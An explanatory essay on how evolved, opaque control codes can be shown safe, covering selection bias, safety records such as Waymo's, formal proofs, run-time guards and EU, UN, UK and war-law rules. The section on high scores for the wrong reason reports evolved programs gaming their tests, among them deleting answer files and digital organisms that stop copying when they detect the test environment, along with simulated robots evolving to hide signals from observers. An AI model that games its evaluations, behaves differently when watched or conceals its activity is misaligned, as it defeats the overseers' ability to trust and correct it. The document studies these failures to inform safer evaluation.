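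A person who relies on an AI model's understanding of code is like a patient who relies on a doctor to know how a drug works. The model has the understanding, and the person has a reason to trust it. That reason is stronger if the model's statements have survived checks that could have exposed an error. Anyone can test the statement "The rule opens a new bin if the item would leave less than 20 units free" by running the code on a thousand items. "The rule balances queue length and machine load" is much harder to test, because almost any behaviour would fit it.

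A computer can also find failures that nobody thought to look for. Bastani and colleagues didn't suspect that a ball near the edge would defeat their tree until Z3 produced the case. They could then see what went wrong, and they found two repairs, the extra node and a slightly longer paddle. Neither the researchers nor the computer would have got there alone. This was possible because the tree was small and the researchers had written down exactly how the ball moves. They couldn't attempt the same proof for the original Pong because they had no such description of it, and engineers have no exact description of how pedestrians and drivers behave on a busy street.

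## How can better performance be shown, and what proof does the law accept?

A developer who can't explain a behavioural code may still be able to show that it works. An evolved code always has a fitness score, usually a high one. But the score is weak evidence of how the code will perform in use, because the search has raised it over many generations by any available means, including ones the designers never considered.

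### High scores for the wrong reason

In 1997 the engineer Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. The runs produced nearly perfect controllers almost at once, even for heavy bombers, which made Feldt suspicious. The controllers were calling for a force too large for the simulator to store. The number rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a landing that put no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

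*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes this story and 31 others, chosen from 90 that researchers had sent in. In some of them, the simulator worked properly but the fitness function was flawed. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. One set of tests for a sorting program checked only that the output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list, which always passes that check. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the tests then gave perfect scores to it and all its competitors.

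Charles Ofria's experiment with digital organisms, programs that copy themselves and mutate, should worry anyone who certifies machines. Ofria wanted to stop the organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so his system measured each new mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted any that was faster than its parent. Speeds held steady for a while, then started to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them.

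Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. This helped, but some organisms evolved to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performs them half the time has an even chance of passing one test. Ten independent tests would let through only about one such organism in a thousand, but each extra test takes time. Ofria eventually solved the problem by monitoring the organisms in the normal environment and deleting any that copied faster than their ancestors had.

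Selection can also remove signs that an observer relies on. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, evolved 100 groups of ten simulated robots in an arena with one source of food and one of poison. A robot gained a point for each moment near the food and lost one for each moment near the poison. Each could flash a blue light that the others could see.

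At first the robots flashed at random. As they became better at finding the food, more of them gathered there, so blue light became a clue to its location. The robots then evolved to approach the light. Only eight of the ten could feed at once, so a robot that flashed beside the food lost points by attracting rivals. The light was most informative in generation 16. By generation 52, the robots flashed much less near food than near poison, and in the last ten generations 61.5% of them never flashed beside the food.

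The fitness function didn't include the light. Concealment spread because flashing lowered a robot's score. It never became complete because, as the light revealed less, fewer robots followed it and flashing lowered the score by less. The blue light would have been a good guide to where the robots were feeding at generation 16, but a poor one at generation 52. The same could happen to any outward sign of what an evolved machine is doing if giving the sign lowers its score.

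Lehman and colleagues collected the most striking cases, so their examples don't show how often such surprises happen. They do say that the most common surprise is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select. In most of their stories, somebody noticed because the score was absurdly good or the behaviour looked ridiculous. A simulator flaw that added 3% to a sensible-looking controller's score would be much harder to spot.

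### The luckiest of two hundred

Suppose that the simulator and the fitness function are both perfect. The best score in a population still overstates how good the winning code is, because the algorithm picks codes partly for their luck. If N codes are all equally good, with a true score of μ, and each measured score carries random error with a standard deviation of σ, the top score will on average be

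$$\mu + z_N\,\sigma, \qquad z_{10} \approx 1.5, \quad z_{200} \approx 2.7.$$

The standard deviation of Robby's average score over 20 sessions is about 11 points. If 200 robots all collected every can, the highest average among them would therefore be about 530, although no robot can average more than 500 in the long run.

Codes usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If true scores vary across the population with a standard deviation of τ, and both the true scores and the errors follow a bell curve, then

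$$\text{expected true lead} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\times\text{measured lead over the population's average}.$$

When the spread of true scores (τ) equals the measurement noise (σ), half of the lead is real. Late in a run the codes tend to be close relatives with similar true scores, so τ is small. If τ is 5 points and σ is 11, only about a sixth of the lead is real.

Testing the chosen code on fresh trials that played no part in choosing it removes the selection bias. Its luck in the old trials doesn't carry over, so the new average is correct apart from ordinary random error, which 2,000 new sessions would reduce to about one point for Robby. A set of fresh trials can be used only once, either to choose a code or to estimate its performance. The 30 extra episodes that Such and colleagues used to choose among their ten best Atari networks improved the choice, but picking the best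 of ten adds a new bias of up to 1.5 standard deviations of the 30-episode average, so an unbiased estimate for the winner needs another set of episodes.

Fresh trials remove luck from the results, but they don't expose an exploit if they use the same simulator. Feldt's controllers would have scored perfectly with any number of new aircraft. Finding their fault requires a different simulator, preferably written by other people, or a test on real equipment. Robby's performance collapsed after a few extra walls were added, so the trials must also resemble the conditions of use.

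### Three hundred million miles without a death

Some failures are so rare that even an honest set of trials may contain none. If a machine fails with probability p on each trial, it gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out values of p that would make the observed record less than 5% likely. For a record with no failures, the largest value left is

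$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that a car kills fewer than one person per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without a death. If one death occurs along the way, the required distance rises to about 470 million miles.

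Kalra and Paddock applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation. American drivers had recently averaged 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it did no worse. That would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths. If the cars are as safe as people, that means 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that autonomous vehicles were safe before their release.

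An evolved code could drive 300 million simulated miles quickly, but those miles would show only how often it fails in the simulator. The statistics are also valid only if the code stays the same. If engineers evolve a new version to fix a fault, the old miles count towards it only so far as the two versions behave alike, and changing a single gene can alter an evolved code's behaviour in situations where nobody expected a change.

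### Waymo's record

The best example of a safety record on this scale comes from Waymo. Its driving system is not an evolved code, but the system's neural networks are as hard to interpret as one, and the company relies partly on results to show that its cars are safe.

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death. The 95% reduction implies about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The percentage is uncertain because the count is so small, but random variation in that count alone would still put the reduction between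 about 85% and 99%.

Waymo does not publish a separate figure for deaths because it says its cars haven't driven far enough for a reliable comparison. The human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles implies about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would narrowly miss the 95% standard. Waymo's record includes at least one fatal crash, in San Francisco, where a speeding vehicle hit a line of cars stopped at a light, among them an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. NBC Bay Area reported that nobody blamed the Waymo. Counted regardless of fault, one fatal crash gives an upper bound of about 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate.

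Waymo chose the methods for its comparison, although it publishes the data and other researchers can repeat the calculation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how researchers reviewed 736 reported crashes of automated vehicles from several companies and kept the 22% that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The advantage was only 35% in San Francisco, and Waymo did 4% worse than human drivers in Austin, where the comparison covered few miles.

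The researchers could not do the same for any other company. US law makes companies report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate how often their cars crash. The IIHS president, David Harkey, said the present data system wasn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

The comparison group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and Waymo's cities have little snow. Beating the average driver on these streets probably prevents many injuries, but it is easier than beating a sober, attentive driver.

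A good average can also hide a specific fault. School officials in Austin said they had documented 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing school buses in the first months of the 2025–26 school year, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. A car that passes a stopped bus usually hits nobody, so these cases might never appear in a crash rate. People noticed them because they knew the rule and were watching. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to correct the software, Autonomous Vehicle International reported.

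### What a proof covers

A safety record takes years to build up, and the machine exposes people to risk in the meantime. A mathematical proof can be completed before the machine starts work, and it covers every case within its scope, including those that no test would have tried. It also doesn't require anyone to understand why the code works. To prove that Robby never tries to walk into a wall, a program would check each of the 128 genes that can be used. The proof would fail for the evolved genome because a few of its genes do send Robby into walls, and the program would list them.

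Proofs about real software used to be so laborious that engineers reserved them for small, critical programs. According to Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity*, the US military's research agency, DARPA, built a helicopter's flight control software this way, and expert hackers then failed to take it over. Language models have made such proofs less laborious. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Claude, working with the formal methods company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). They concern the compiled code that a processor executes, so a fault introduced by the compiler can't go undetected.

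Claude turned existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes, into statements about all inputs. The resulting guarantee covers 239 entry points, the places where a test hands data to a library. For any input under 64 megabytes, the program will exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Claude also found bugs that years of testing had missed.

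The guarantee holds for a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and a real machine could differ from the model. It also does not cover whether the output is correct, so an image decoder that turned every picture upside down could still satisfy it.

Proving that a program gives the right output requires an exact statement of what the right output is. Cryptography has such statements. A Google DeepMind team and its AI agents wrote a specification of the encryption in the messaging app Signal and proved that the compiled code matches it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. For most software, somebody has to write the specification first, and Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people use the product.

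The main limit on proofs about autonomous machines is that some of what the machines must do has no exact specification. Parts of these machines have clear specifications. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) reports that an almost fully automated system proved over 1,200 theorems about three existing programs and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. But no one has written an exact definition of driving safely past a school, and a car whose software has been proved never to crash could still hit a child. Proofs that only rule out harmful actions also fail to catch a controller that stops working, as happened in the steel-rolling study.

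A proof can rule out only hazards that someone has specified, so proofs are most useful for evolved codes when the dangerous outcome is easy to define but checking every case is hard.

### A guard that can overrule the code

Engineers can also leave the evolved code unproved and put a small, simple guard program between it and the machine's motors. The guard checks each action the code proposes, lets safe ones through, and replaces forbidden ones. Only the guard has to be understood and proved. Engineers call this run-time assurance, and the F-16 fighter already has such a system, which takes over from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor" that would apply the idea to the use of lethal force.

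A guard for Robby needs only one rule, which is to replace any move that would lead into a wall with a move in a random free direction. This guarantees that Robby never hits a wall, for all 7^243 possible genomes and for any arrangement of walls that leaves it a free neighbouring square. When the code calls for a random move, the guard has to check the direction actually drawn. The guard would not stop Robby from stepping back and forth between two squares until the session ends, since neither move is forbidden.

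The replacement move also matters, because if the guard made Robby stay put instead of moving at random, Robby would sense the same situation on the next turn, propose the same move, and stay there for the rest of the session.

For a car, a guard might allow the code to keep its speed only if

$$v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2b} < d,$$

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act, b the rate at which they slow the car, and d the distance to the nearest obstacle. The left side is the distance the car needs to stop. With a delay of half a second and braking of 6 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) needs 26 metres and one at 20 metres per second needs 43. If there is an obstacle 30 metres ahead, the guard lets the first car continue for the moment and brakes the second. As long as it checks often enough, and allows for the distance covered between checks,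 the car always has room to stop before a stationary obstacle, whatever the evolved code wanted to do.

The guarantee depends on its input numbers. On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car at only 3 metres per second squared. The first car would then need 45 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle at about 34 km/h. The guard also needs the obstacle's position, which in a car comes from cameras and other sensors, with neural networks interpreting their data. If the networks miss a pedestrian, the guard will too.

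A guard also needs a safe replacement action. Robby can always be sent another way, but a fighter can't stop in mid-air, and even a car can be in danger when it stands still. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Other drivers were responsible for most of them, and in 48 another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When Waymo's behaviour contributed, the cause was almost always excessive caution. One Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways entered one by mistake and stopped in the right-hand lane. About two minutes later, a driver trying to get round it collided with a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

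When the guard is added also matters. A code that evolved without one has never been selected for what happens after an intervention. If the guard is there from the start and interventions carry no penalty, selection will probably favour codes that rely on it, for instance by driving fast and leaving the braking to the guard. The simplest remedy is to evolve the code with the guard in place and subtract points each time the guard intervenes, which also gives the designers a count of how often the code selected a forbidden action.

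### What the EU's AI Act requires

Lawmakers must decide which of these forms of evidence to accept. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires both performance and some degree of intelligibility. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education, credit decisions, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their lives, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions. Article 13 requires a system's operation to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its capacities and limitations, notice when something goes wrong, and override or stop it. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a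 right to an explanation of the system's role in them.

These duties require much less than full interpretability. An overseer has to understand what an output means and when not to trust it, but the Act doesn't require anyone to explain why the code works or predict the effects of changing it. A provider could probably use an evolved neural network if it tested the network thoroughly, documented its limits and supplied good explanations of individual decisions. Regulators and courts have yet to settle whether explanations added afterwards are good enough, given how misleading they can be.

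The duties also do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that came into force on 27 July, postponed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into products until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association.

More importantly, the Act mostly leaves out the machines whose mistakes can kill most directly. It exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Cars remain under separate EU rules for vehicle approval, and the Act only requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new approval rules.

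### What road-vehicle law requires

Those separate rules rely heavily on performance. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles suggests a target of one death per ten million hours of operation. By the same arithmetic, demonstrating this from a driving record alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 miles an hour. No manufacturer could do that before approval, so under the regulation authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management and hazard analysis, run tests on tracks and roads, and require reports once the vehicles are in service.

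The United Nations sets vehicle standards that many countries apply, including EU members, the UK and Japan. Its Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. These systems must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. To define "preventable" in situations such as another car cutting in, the regulation describes a model driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The system must avoid the collisions that this driver would avoid. The manufacturer must also give the authorities documents explaining what the system is designed to do and how it responds to faults. An evolved code could meet the driving standard without anyone understanding it, but its makers might find these documents hard to write.

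Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar human standard. Its safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads that are safer overall than they would otherwise be. The government has planned to start running the full system in the second half of 2027.

A record like Waymo's would not settle the first of these questions, because it compares the cars with all drivers. Waymo has compared its system in simulation with a driver who is sober and watching the danger, but it says it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The British Act creates inspectors with the power to investigate incidents and makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or to withhold it, but it doesn't require companies to explain their code in advance.

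The United States demands the least proof in advance. No federal agency approves a driving system before companies put it on the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires crash reports and can investigate defects and order recalls. After a Waymo struck a child near a school in January 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened a preliminary evaluation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. One injury barely changes a crash rate calculated over hundreds of millions of miles, but it was enough to start an investigation. Investigators need to find out why the car did what it did and whether it would do so again, which they can't learn from a crash rate.

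### What the law of war requires

Weapons have no equivalent of a public safety record, because the law requires an assessment before anyone uses them. Under Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The protocol binds more than 170 states. The United States isn't one of them, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy.

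The article requires foresight but sets no failure rate and prescribes no tests. A reviewer must be able to say, for instance, whether an autonomous weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians in the places where commanders intend to use it. Test results help only if the tests resemble those places, and an enemy has good reason to create situations that the tests left out. A targeting code that evolved in a simulator is poorly suited to this review because it might depend on features of the simulated battlefield that nobody has identified.

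Reviewers could approve such a weapon more easily if a guard confined it to narrow conditions, such as shooting down incoming missiles over the open sea, because they would have far fewer circumstances to foresee. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war but can't make it, argued in 2021 that states should ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

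The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires both realistic testing against opponents who adapt and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Operators need to know what the weapon is doing and how to switch it off, which takes far less understanding than knowing why its code chooses one target over another.

States carry out Article 36 reviews themselves, and few publish the results. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much a reviewer understood about an approved weapon, or whether the reviewer relied only on its test scores.

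## Does better performance make transparency unnecessary?

Some philosophers and engineers think a reviewer may be right to look only at test scores. Suppose an evolved code kills fewer people than any code its designers can explain. If they choose an explainable code instead, more people die, and the engineers' understanding of the code does not help those people. This argument has serious defenders in military ethics, medicine and the philosophy of science.

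### Better than the average soldier

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who proposed the ethical governor, set a standard for autonomous weapons in the 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. They have to behave better than the average human soldier, but they need not be morally perfect. As evidence that soldiers don't always behave well, Arkin relied mainly on a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army's medical command. About one in ten soldiers and marines said they had hit or kicked a civilian, or damaged civilian property, when it wasn't necessary.

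The philosopher Don Howard, who with Muntean proposed evolving moral agents from data on human conduct, defends Arkin's standard in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*. A machine feels no fear, hunger or fatigue and doesn't want revenge for a dead friend. It also has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure, where a soldier might reasonably shoot first.

Arkin's governor enforces this caution by checking each proposed shot against the laws of war and the rules of engagement for the mission. If the conditions are c₁ to cₙ, the robot may fire only when

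$$c_1 \wedge c_2 \wedge \dots \wedge c_n$$

holds, which means that every condition is met. A condition that the robot can't confirm counts as unmet, so adding conditions can only make it fire less often. A human operator can override the governor, after a warning that the shot may be a war crime. As Howard points out, another army could build the same machine with "fire" as the default.

In October 2015 an American aircraft destroyed the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Howard thinks a drone with such a governor would not have attacked it, because the drone's list of protected places would have included the hospital. But the US military's investigation found that the crew had taken off without that list. A drone sent out in the same hurry, without the list, would have had to recognise the building by its markings at night.

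Arkin does not think good results are enough. He objects to weapons whose moral behaviour comes from neural networks or learning algorithms, because such a robot can't reconstruct the reasoning behind a choice or justify it, and its operator can't reliably predict what it will do. He regards the ability to justify choices as the minimum requirement for a moral machine. Both objections apply to an evolved network, whereas a lawyer can read the governor's conditions.

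Howard replies that people are not fully predictable either, and that they make up the reasons for a moral choice afterwards, when someone asks them to justify it. He sees no reason to demand more of a robot, and he expects methods such as rule extraction to give robots justifications of the same kind.

Psychologists have good evidence that people do this. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked why they had picked it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, they usually gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

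But this evidence also weakens Howard's remedy. If a justification made up afterwards tells us little about why a person acted, a similar one tells us equally little about why a robot did. Human justifications have other uses, though. When a soldier says "I thought he was armed", investigators can check this against video and witnesses, and the soldier has accepted a standard that others can apply to the soldier's next decision. A generated explanation of a network's choice commits nobody to anything unless somebody promises to change the network when the explanation turns out to be false.

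John Zerilli and colleagues made the charge of a double standard more generally in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). Judges explain their decisions by giving reasons, such as the risk that a defendant will flee, rather than by describing their neurons, and nobody can check whether those reasons were the real cause. Zerilli and colleagues think machines should give the same kind of explanation, and that it is unfair to demand a detailed account of their inner workings when we have never expected one from people.

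They are right that nobody needs an account of every weight, but there are still reasons to ask more of a machine than of a person. People share a psychology, so they can roughly predict when others will fail, for instance when they are tired, angry or in a hurry. Nobody can predict an evolved code's failures this way, and it may fail in a situation that looks easy, as Robby did when a few extra walls appeared. People also fail separately. If one driver in a thousand misreads a certain road sign, the sign causes an occasional crash, but if a shared code misreads it, every car in the fleet will. In a 2022 reply to this debate, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh also argued for holding algorithms to a higher standard than people in some situations.

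### Treatments that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London offers a better precedent than human rationalisation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it works, and have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without a settled explanation, justifying both by the fact that patients got better.

London adds that plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would make it less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. Many experts expected the vitamins to protect them, but the people who took them developed cancer and died at higher rates than the control group. London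 thinks that a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones is a "lethal prejudice" where knowledge of causes is this incomplete. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, he also says that professionals routinely overrate their own ability to make diagnoses and predictions, and underrate statistical methods.

Evolved codes give this warning some support. One expert who read the evolved routing programs praised a scoring rule that the program turned out not to need.

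But London's tolerance has conditions. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks it was tested on in trials. He wants developers to look for circumstances in which its accuracy drops, compare it with standard care before release and keep auditing it afterwards. A drug also stays the same from batch to batch and human bodies change slowly, whereas street conditions change faster and an enemy adapts deliberately. The precedent therefore suits an evolved code that does one narrow job in a stable setting much better than one that drives or fights in the open.

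Medicine also usually has a doctor between the machine and the patient. A 2025 review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against all unexplained medical AI. Doctors can ignore a recommendation that makes no sense to them. The case for explanations added afterwards also relies on the doctor. According to *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, even approximate explanations can help clinicians understand how a system behaves, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions. These benefits shrink when the machine acts before anyone sees its recommendation.

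### Reliability without looking inside

Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge, gives the case for opaque machines a more general basis. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight can know that it is raining by looking out of the window, without knowing how eyes work. *Grounds for trust* (2019) applied this idea to computer simulations, and Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends it to algorithms in general. On his account, a person is justified in believing a reliable algorithm's output even if nobody has traced how the algorithm reached it.

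Durán argues that good test scores alone don't justify relying on a system's output. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It was right about 95% of the time. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original network had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that its output still can't justify the belief that somebody is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted body of knowledge connects it to the distance between a person's eyes.

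Another objection is that the network's record on this collection of photographs would badly mislead anyone who relied on it to predict results among the general public. About 730 of the photographs showed people who were wanted or convicted. If the network classifies 95% of each group correctly, more than 90% of the people it labels as criminals in the collection really belong to that group. Suppose a police force then applies it to 10,000 members of the public, 100 of whom are criminals. With the same error rates, it would flag 95 criminals and 495 innocent people, so only 16% of its accusations would be correct.

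Durán therefore asks for more than a record. He wants technical evidence, such as validation against real data, evidence that the program's categories fit established science, and results that outside experts have debated and replicated. A system can also be reliable in one place and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which advises on cancer treatment, succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnosis. Durán's approach wouldn't require anyone to understand an evolved driving code, but it would require a good deal of knowledge about how engineers had built and tested it.

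### The loan that nobody can explain

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue for transparency using the example of a bank that assesses mortgage applications with an algorithm. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that this is impossible because the algorithm isn't given applicants' race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and when someone submits ten test applications from equally qualified people, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network or a genetic algorithm produced by directed evolution, finding out why may be nearly impossible. If it is a decision tree, an auditor may discover that it uses addresses to mark down people who used to live in very poor areas.

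In this example, statistics and test applications reveal the discrimination without anyone inspecting the algorithm. Testers could also send in pairs of applications that differ only in the address, but they would have to suspect the address first. Someone reading a short tree could see that it uses the address without suspecting it beforehand. But nobody can audit a tree by eye when it is as large as the one that copied a simulated running robot, which had 9,757 nodes.

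Bostrom and Yudkowsky also want an algorithm that takes over a social function to be predictable to the people it affects. Courts follow past decisions even when a new rule might be better, partly because people need to know in advance how a judge will treat a contract. A more accurate algorithm could be worse in this respect if nobody could anticipate its decisions. Predictability matters on roads too, because other drivers have to guess what a driverless car will do next.

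Bostrom and Yudkowsky don't require every action to be predictable. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't foresee its moves against Garry Kasparov, and if they could have, it would have played no better than they did. But they could predict that its moves would tend to lead to winning positions, because they had built it to search for such moves. Bostrom and Yudkowsky therefore suggest verifying what a more general AI is trying to do.

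An inspector may find nothing of this kind to verify in an evolved code. Robby's table lists 243 actions that scored well together, but it doesn't contain the goal of collecting cans. That goal was in the fitness function, which plays no part in the robot's decisions once evolution has finished.

### Does the readable version really perform worse?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes the assumption that people have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. Her 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, compares a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences with COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. COMPAS can draw on more than 130 pieces of information, but the three rules predicted new arrests about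 as accurately.

Rudin's general reason is that when data allow many models of nearly equal accuracy, at least one of them is likely to be simple. She also thinks that explaining a black box is a poor substitute for using a simple model. An explanation that matched the black box's output in every case would itself be a complete model and could replace the black box. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version of the rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

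This answers the performance argument, because choosing a readable code that performs equally well loses no lives. On simple control tasks, results with evolved rules mostly support Rudin's view. Her case is harder to make for camera images, although her group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with typical examples. Even there, the weaker rule would be useful, because a developer who has never seriously tried to build a readable version can't know how many lives the opaque one saves.

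Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, expects machines to learn their ethics but still requires them to explain their decisions. In his 2014 article *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, he assumes that automated cars will sometimes crash and that choosing how to crash is partly a moral decision, which nobody knows how to code fully. He proposes that engineers begin with simple, widely accepted rules, such as preferring an injury to a death. The software would later learn from human judgments about crashes, within limits set by those rules. Finally, the car would have to express its decisions in natural language, so that people could understand and correct reasoning they couldn't otherwise follow.

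Language models have since made it easy to produce the explanations Goodall requires, but it is still difficult to check whether they are true. Suppose the explanation after a crash is that the car swerved to avoid a cyclist. Engineers can test this by replaying the crash in a simulator without the cyclist. If the car still swerves, the explanation is false. Goodall's requirement would be much more useful if it included a test like this.

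### Against the norm of transparency

Christopher Santos-Lang defends evolved and learning machines by questioning the norm of transparency. In *Ethics for Artificial Intelligences* (2011), he writes that we have no better reason to expect learning machines to turn out immoral than to expect our own children to. He has also argued that each generation must be free to change its norms, including those of transparency and predictability, and that machines are easier to hack than people partly because people aren't fully transparent or predictable.

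Santos-Lang, in *Our Responsibility to Manage Evaluative Diversity*, gives a more developed version. Some machines follow fixed rules, some keep whatever strategy has worked best so far, some favour their closest connections, and some, which he calls gadflies, generate unpredictable alternatives. He thinks successful teams need all of these, much as an ecosystem needs different species. His example is a financial trading program that works like a very small genetic algorithm. One component mutates the trading rules at random, another applies the rules exactly, and the program keeps whichever version earns more in simulated trading. He says later versions can yield more profit but never less, though this holds only for simulated profit.

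The comparison with children is weaker than it looks, because parents can draw on the experience of many earlier families, and each child spends years among people who correct it. An evolved code has no comparable history, and its owners can copy it into thousands of machines in a day.

Santos-Lang's point about hackers is really an argument for variety. If every car in a fleet runs the same evolved code, an attacker who finds a weakness by trial and error can use it on all of them, even if the code is opaque to its owners. Several different codes would protect the fleet better, and all of them could be readable. His gadflies also usually work inside larger systems that limit what they can do, as an evolved code would under a readable governor.

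Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, are more worried, although some of them build evolving robots. They consider robots whose bodies and control programs evolve in the physical world. Engineers would design the process that produces the robot instead of the robot itself, which the paper calls "second order engineering". This weakens their control over the result, and the researchers point out that people usually need some control over an outcome to be responsible for it. Selection for a task also doesn't account for side effects, so robots that need building material might evolve to take houses apart for the stones.

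Eiben and colleagues would allow robots to reproduce only in a central facility, which could limit their numbers, test each new robot and stop reproduction. They also suggest a compulsory data recorder, like an aircraft's, because robots could evolve to stop sharing information about what they do. This is plausible, since the simulated robots that evolved to stop flashing beside food did something similar.

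They acknowledge that such concerns may seem far-fetched now. Engineers usually freeze an evolved code before using it, which restores much of their control because they can test the finished code and refuse to release it. If the code keeps evolving in use, its performance record comes from earlier versions and may not apply to the current one.

### When conditions change

People want to see inside a decision system for several reasons, and a performance record meets some of these needs much better than others. It is least useful for predicting failure in conditions it doesn't cover.

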